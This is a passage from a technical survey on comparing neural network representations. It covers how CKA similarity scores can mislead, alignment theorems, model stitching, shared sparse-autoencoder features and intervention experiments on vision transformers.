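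Lampinen and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the order of learning, because networks learn easy properties first. When they trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. They also attribute the bias to the greater number of ways to compute a hard property. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of two inputs is on" as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each method needs different intermediate units. A low similarity score between two networks that compute the same hard property may therefore reflect a real difference in their algorithms, even though their function is the same.

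The size and even the direction of the bias depended on training details. For pictures of coloured, textured shapes, plain convolutional networks used most variance in their representations for colour and ResNets used most for shape, although both learned colour more easily and could output all three properties. Transformers trained on sequences used more variance for properties they had to output earlier. Simple networks trained with one common optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, used slightly more variance for the hard property.

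Most of these networks were small and the tasks artificial, and the image experiments included no ViTs. *Representation biases* (2025) describes the bias as fairly general and cites similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data. If the bias also holds for ViTs, training objectives could change how much variance a property accounts for in the representation without changing whether the network computes that property. That might explain why MAE has low CKA with supervised models and weak linear-probe results, yet does well after fine-tuning, but no one has tested this explanation directly.

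### Low scores between networks with the same function

For linear networks, we can derive exactly how far representations may differ while the function stays fixed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks that compute $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, where $W_1x$ is the hidden representation. As in the argument for CCA's invariance, a change to $W_2$ can undo any invertible map of the hidden layer, so the representation can change while every output stays the same.

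A network that only has to copy two inputs can multiply the first by 10 on the way into the hidden layer and by 0.1 on the way out, leaving the second unchanged. Another network can scale the second input this way and leave the first unchanged. Both copy perfectly. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the hidden-layer variances are 100 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 100 in the second. CKA between the two is then 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

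Braun and colleagues derived all the optimal solutions for such networks and found that the hidden layer is almost arbitrary. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

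Real networks rarely look like this, and the paper investigates why. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the hidden layer, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where the columns of *X* are the inputs. Suppose each input in the copying example has a total squared value of 1 across the data. Plain copying then gives a sum of 4, while each of the stretched solutions gives 102. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same Gram matrix, so their CKA is 1.

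This may explain why separately trained networks are similar. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes training towards similar low-norm solutions, and ViT training commonly includes it. However, the proof covers only networks with two linear layers. In tests on digits, nonlinear networks with stretched or superfluous units were also more sensitive to noise in the weights, but this didn't show that robust nonlinear networks must share one geometry.

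Stretching a feature and then undoing the stretch hardly amounts to a new algorithm, so these examples also show that a low score doesn't establish a different one. *Contravariance Theory* gives a sharper example, in which two networks with the same output can predict each other's activations perfectly through a linear map. The first contains *M* copies of one feature and a single copy of a second, uncorrelated feature of equal variance. The other network has one copy of the first feature and *M* copies of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight of a repeated feature among its copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both. Their CKA is

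$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

This is 1 for a single copy, 0.20 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 100. A linear map can average the copies or repeat them, so linear prediction is perfect in all three cases.

The implication does hold in the other direction, but only near the maximum. The paper proves that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation with one overall rescaling turns one representation approximately into the other. Rewritten as a share of variance, its general bound on the unexplained part is

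$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

PR is the participation ratio of the layer being predicted, and *r* is at most the sum of the two layers' widths, which is 1,536 for two ViT-B layers. With a participation ratio of 25, the bound guarantees less than 10% unexplained variance only if CKA exceeds 0.9999, and it guarantees nothing at a CKA of 0.9.

### When a hard task forces agreement

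*Contravariance Theory* mainly aims to prove that networks' activations must sometimes align. It starts from Cao and Yamins's informal principle that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. The theorems distinguish two kinds of alignment. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from their scale.

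The first theorem is that weak alignment in two adjacent layers implies strong alignment of the units that the task needs. This follows from the nonlinearity between the layers. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its output bends where the input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove that bend or move it to different images. If such a map relates the two networks both before and after the nonlinearity, the bends must occur for the same images in both, so each unit that the task needs has a counterpart in the other network.

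The number of matched units depends on the difficulty of the task. If any network of the given design needs at least *m* active units in a layer of *d* units to solve the task, then at least *m*/*d* of the layer's units must match. In a layer of 1,000 units, at least 75% must match if the task needs 750 active units, and at least 1% if it needs 10. The clock and pizza networks are consistent with this, since modular addition is easy enough to allow several solutions.

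A second theorem shows that if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at the last layer, strong alignment follows in each earlier layer in turn. The exceptions are a set of weights with zero volume, so randomly chosen weights would practically never be among them. Matching units at every layer for all inputs would come close to showing that two networks run the same algorithm.

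In transformers, the result applies to the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. The residual stream aligns only up to a linear map, so its individual features need not match. The paper uses this to reinterpret an earlier study of ViTs that failed to find matching features in the residual stream and the CLS token. Researchers looking for matching units should examine the MLP's hidden units instead.

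The paper concludes that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but this depends on several untested conditions. Trained networks may contain many redundant units, and training may favour weights that are exceptions to the result. When the final layers agree only approximately, the permitted error grows by a separate factor at each earlier layer, and the paper doesn't calculate these factors for any standard architecture. It predicts that large models use a moderate or high share of their units, and suggests pruning experiments to test this.

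The theorems are also of little use for comparing models trained with different objectives. They apply to networks that solve the same task or agree at the final layer, whereas MAE and DINO have different losses, and their final CLS tokens contain very different amounts of class information. Comparing two DINO models trained from different seeds would be a more suitable test.

### Stitching one model to another

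Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher runs an image through the first blocks of model A, passes the result through a small connector, and feeds the output into the remaining blocks of model B. The researcher trains only the connector. If the combined model is about as accurate as B, then A's representation contains what B's later blocks need, in a form that the connector can translate.

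Stitching has an advantage over CKA because a difference affects the result only if it affects the later blocks. A linear connector can undo the stretching and copying in the examples above, so stitching would succeed despite a CKA of 0.02. Davari and colleagues showed that shifting the representations of some images along one direction can bring CKA close to zero, but the connector can discard this shift if the later blocks don't use that direction. Conversely, stitching should fail if A lacks a low-variance feature that B needs, even if the CKA between them is high.

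But stitching tests only whether the two networks' representations are compatible where they are joined, so it can succeed even if the networks use different algorithms before or after that point. The outline-based dog detector would work well with the later layers of the fur-based one on ordinary photographs, because both detectors produce the same feature. A clock network and a pizza network with the same frequencies could exchange number vectors after a rotation, although they use those vectors differently.

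The connector can also perform part of the computation. A linear map between two ViT-B layers has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 trainable parameters. If it is trained on class labels, it may learn to give B activations that lead to correct answers but that B never produces on its own. One safeguard is to train the connector to reproduce B's activations instead, and use accuracy only as the final test. Another is to stitch from an untrained network, which shows how much the connector and B's remaining blocks can achieve without learned features from A. Images with conflicting cues would show whether the combined model follows A's cues or B's.

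A poor result is also ambiguous, because it might come from the connector's design. A connector that treats each token separately can't map between different patch grids, such as those of DINOv2 and DINO.

### Features that several models share

Sparse autoencoders can help show what two models have in common, which a similarity score doesn't. Researchers can interpret each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary (its list of possible features) by looking at the images that activate it most. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one dictionary for several vision models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different contrastive loss. The entropy of a feature's activity across models shows whether it occurs in all of them or mainly in one.

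Some features occurred almost only in DINOv2 and responded to depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners or the top faces of boxes. One feature specific to SigLIP responded to both musical instruments and written notes, and another responded to the letter C. These two features fit SigLIP's training on captions. Differences in training data, as well as in the objective, could have contributed to these results.

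The dictionary receives only activations, so a shared feature can still have different causes in different models. The outline-based and fur-based detectors would both activate a single "dog" feature. Lampinen and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours high-variance features. A feature that a model computes may therefore be missing from its list because it is weak in that model. A single dictionary may also merge features that are only roughly alike. Training a separate dictionary for each model and matching the features afterwards would help to detect such merging.

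*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison between objectives by training a separate network to reconstruct photographs from the final patch features of SigLIP and of SigLIP2. The two models have the same architecture and similar training data, but SigLIP2 adds captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction to the contrastive loss. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes, so they retain more visual detail.

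The same study found a rotation of the features that swapped red and blue in the reconstructed images. If this rotation matched the colour swap exactly, the features of a set of photographs and those of their colour-swapped versions would have a CKA of 1. But a layer that reads colour from fixed directions would produce different outputs for the two sets.

### Ablation and other interventions

Interventions test which parts of a representation a network uses. Lampinen and colleagues studied a network that reports two properties of its input, one easy and one hard. For each property, they computed the difference between the typical activations with and without it. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer about that property for every test input. Only very large changes affected its answer about the other property. The hard property needed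 smaller changes than the easy one. A direction with little variance, which CKA and RSA almost ignore, thus controlled one of the outputs.

An intervention can also distinguish algorithms whose representations look alike. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the number vectors, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for particular differences between the two inputs, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The number vectors lay on circles in both networks, so their shape alone could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

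Ablation, which removes a component and measures the damage, can also mislead. In Jiang and colleagues' work on high-norm tokens, an ablation alone might have suggested that the large values had to be in the patches where they appeared, although moving them into an extra token did almost no harm. Conversely, if a layer holds ten copies of a feature, removing one may change little even though the network depends on that feature.

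A useful experiment would apply the same intervention to two ViTs and compare which images each then gets wrong. The offset heads are good candidates for intervention because every objective produced them. A researcher could replace each head's output with its average over many images, which disturbs later layers less than setting it to zero. If DINO and MoCo-v3 then failed on different images, that would be evidence that they use these heads differently, even if their CKA is high. Failures on the same images would support a shared mechanism but not prove it, since two circuits can depend on the same kind of head for different reasons.
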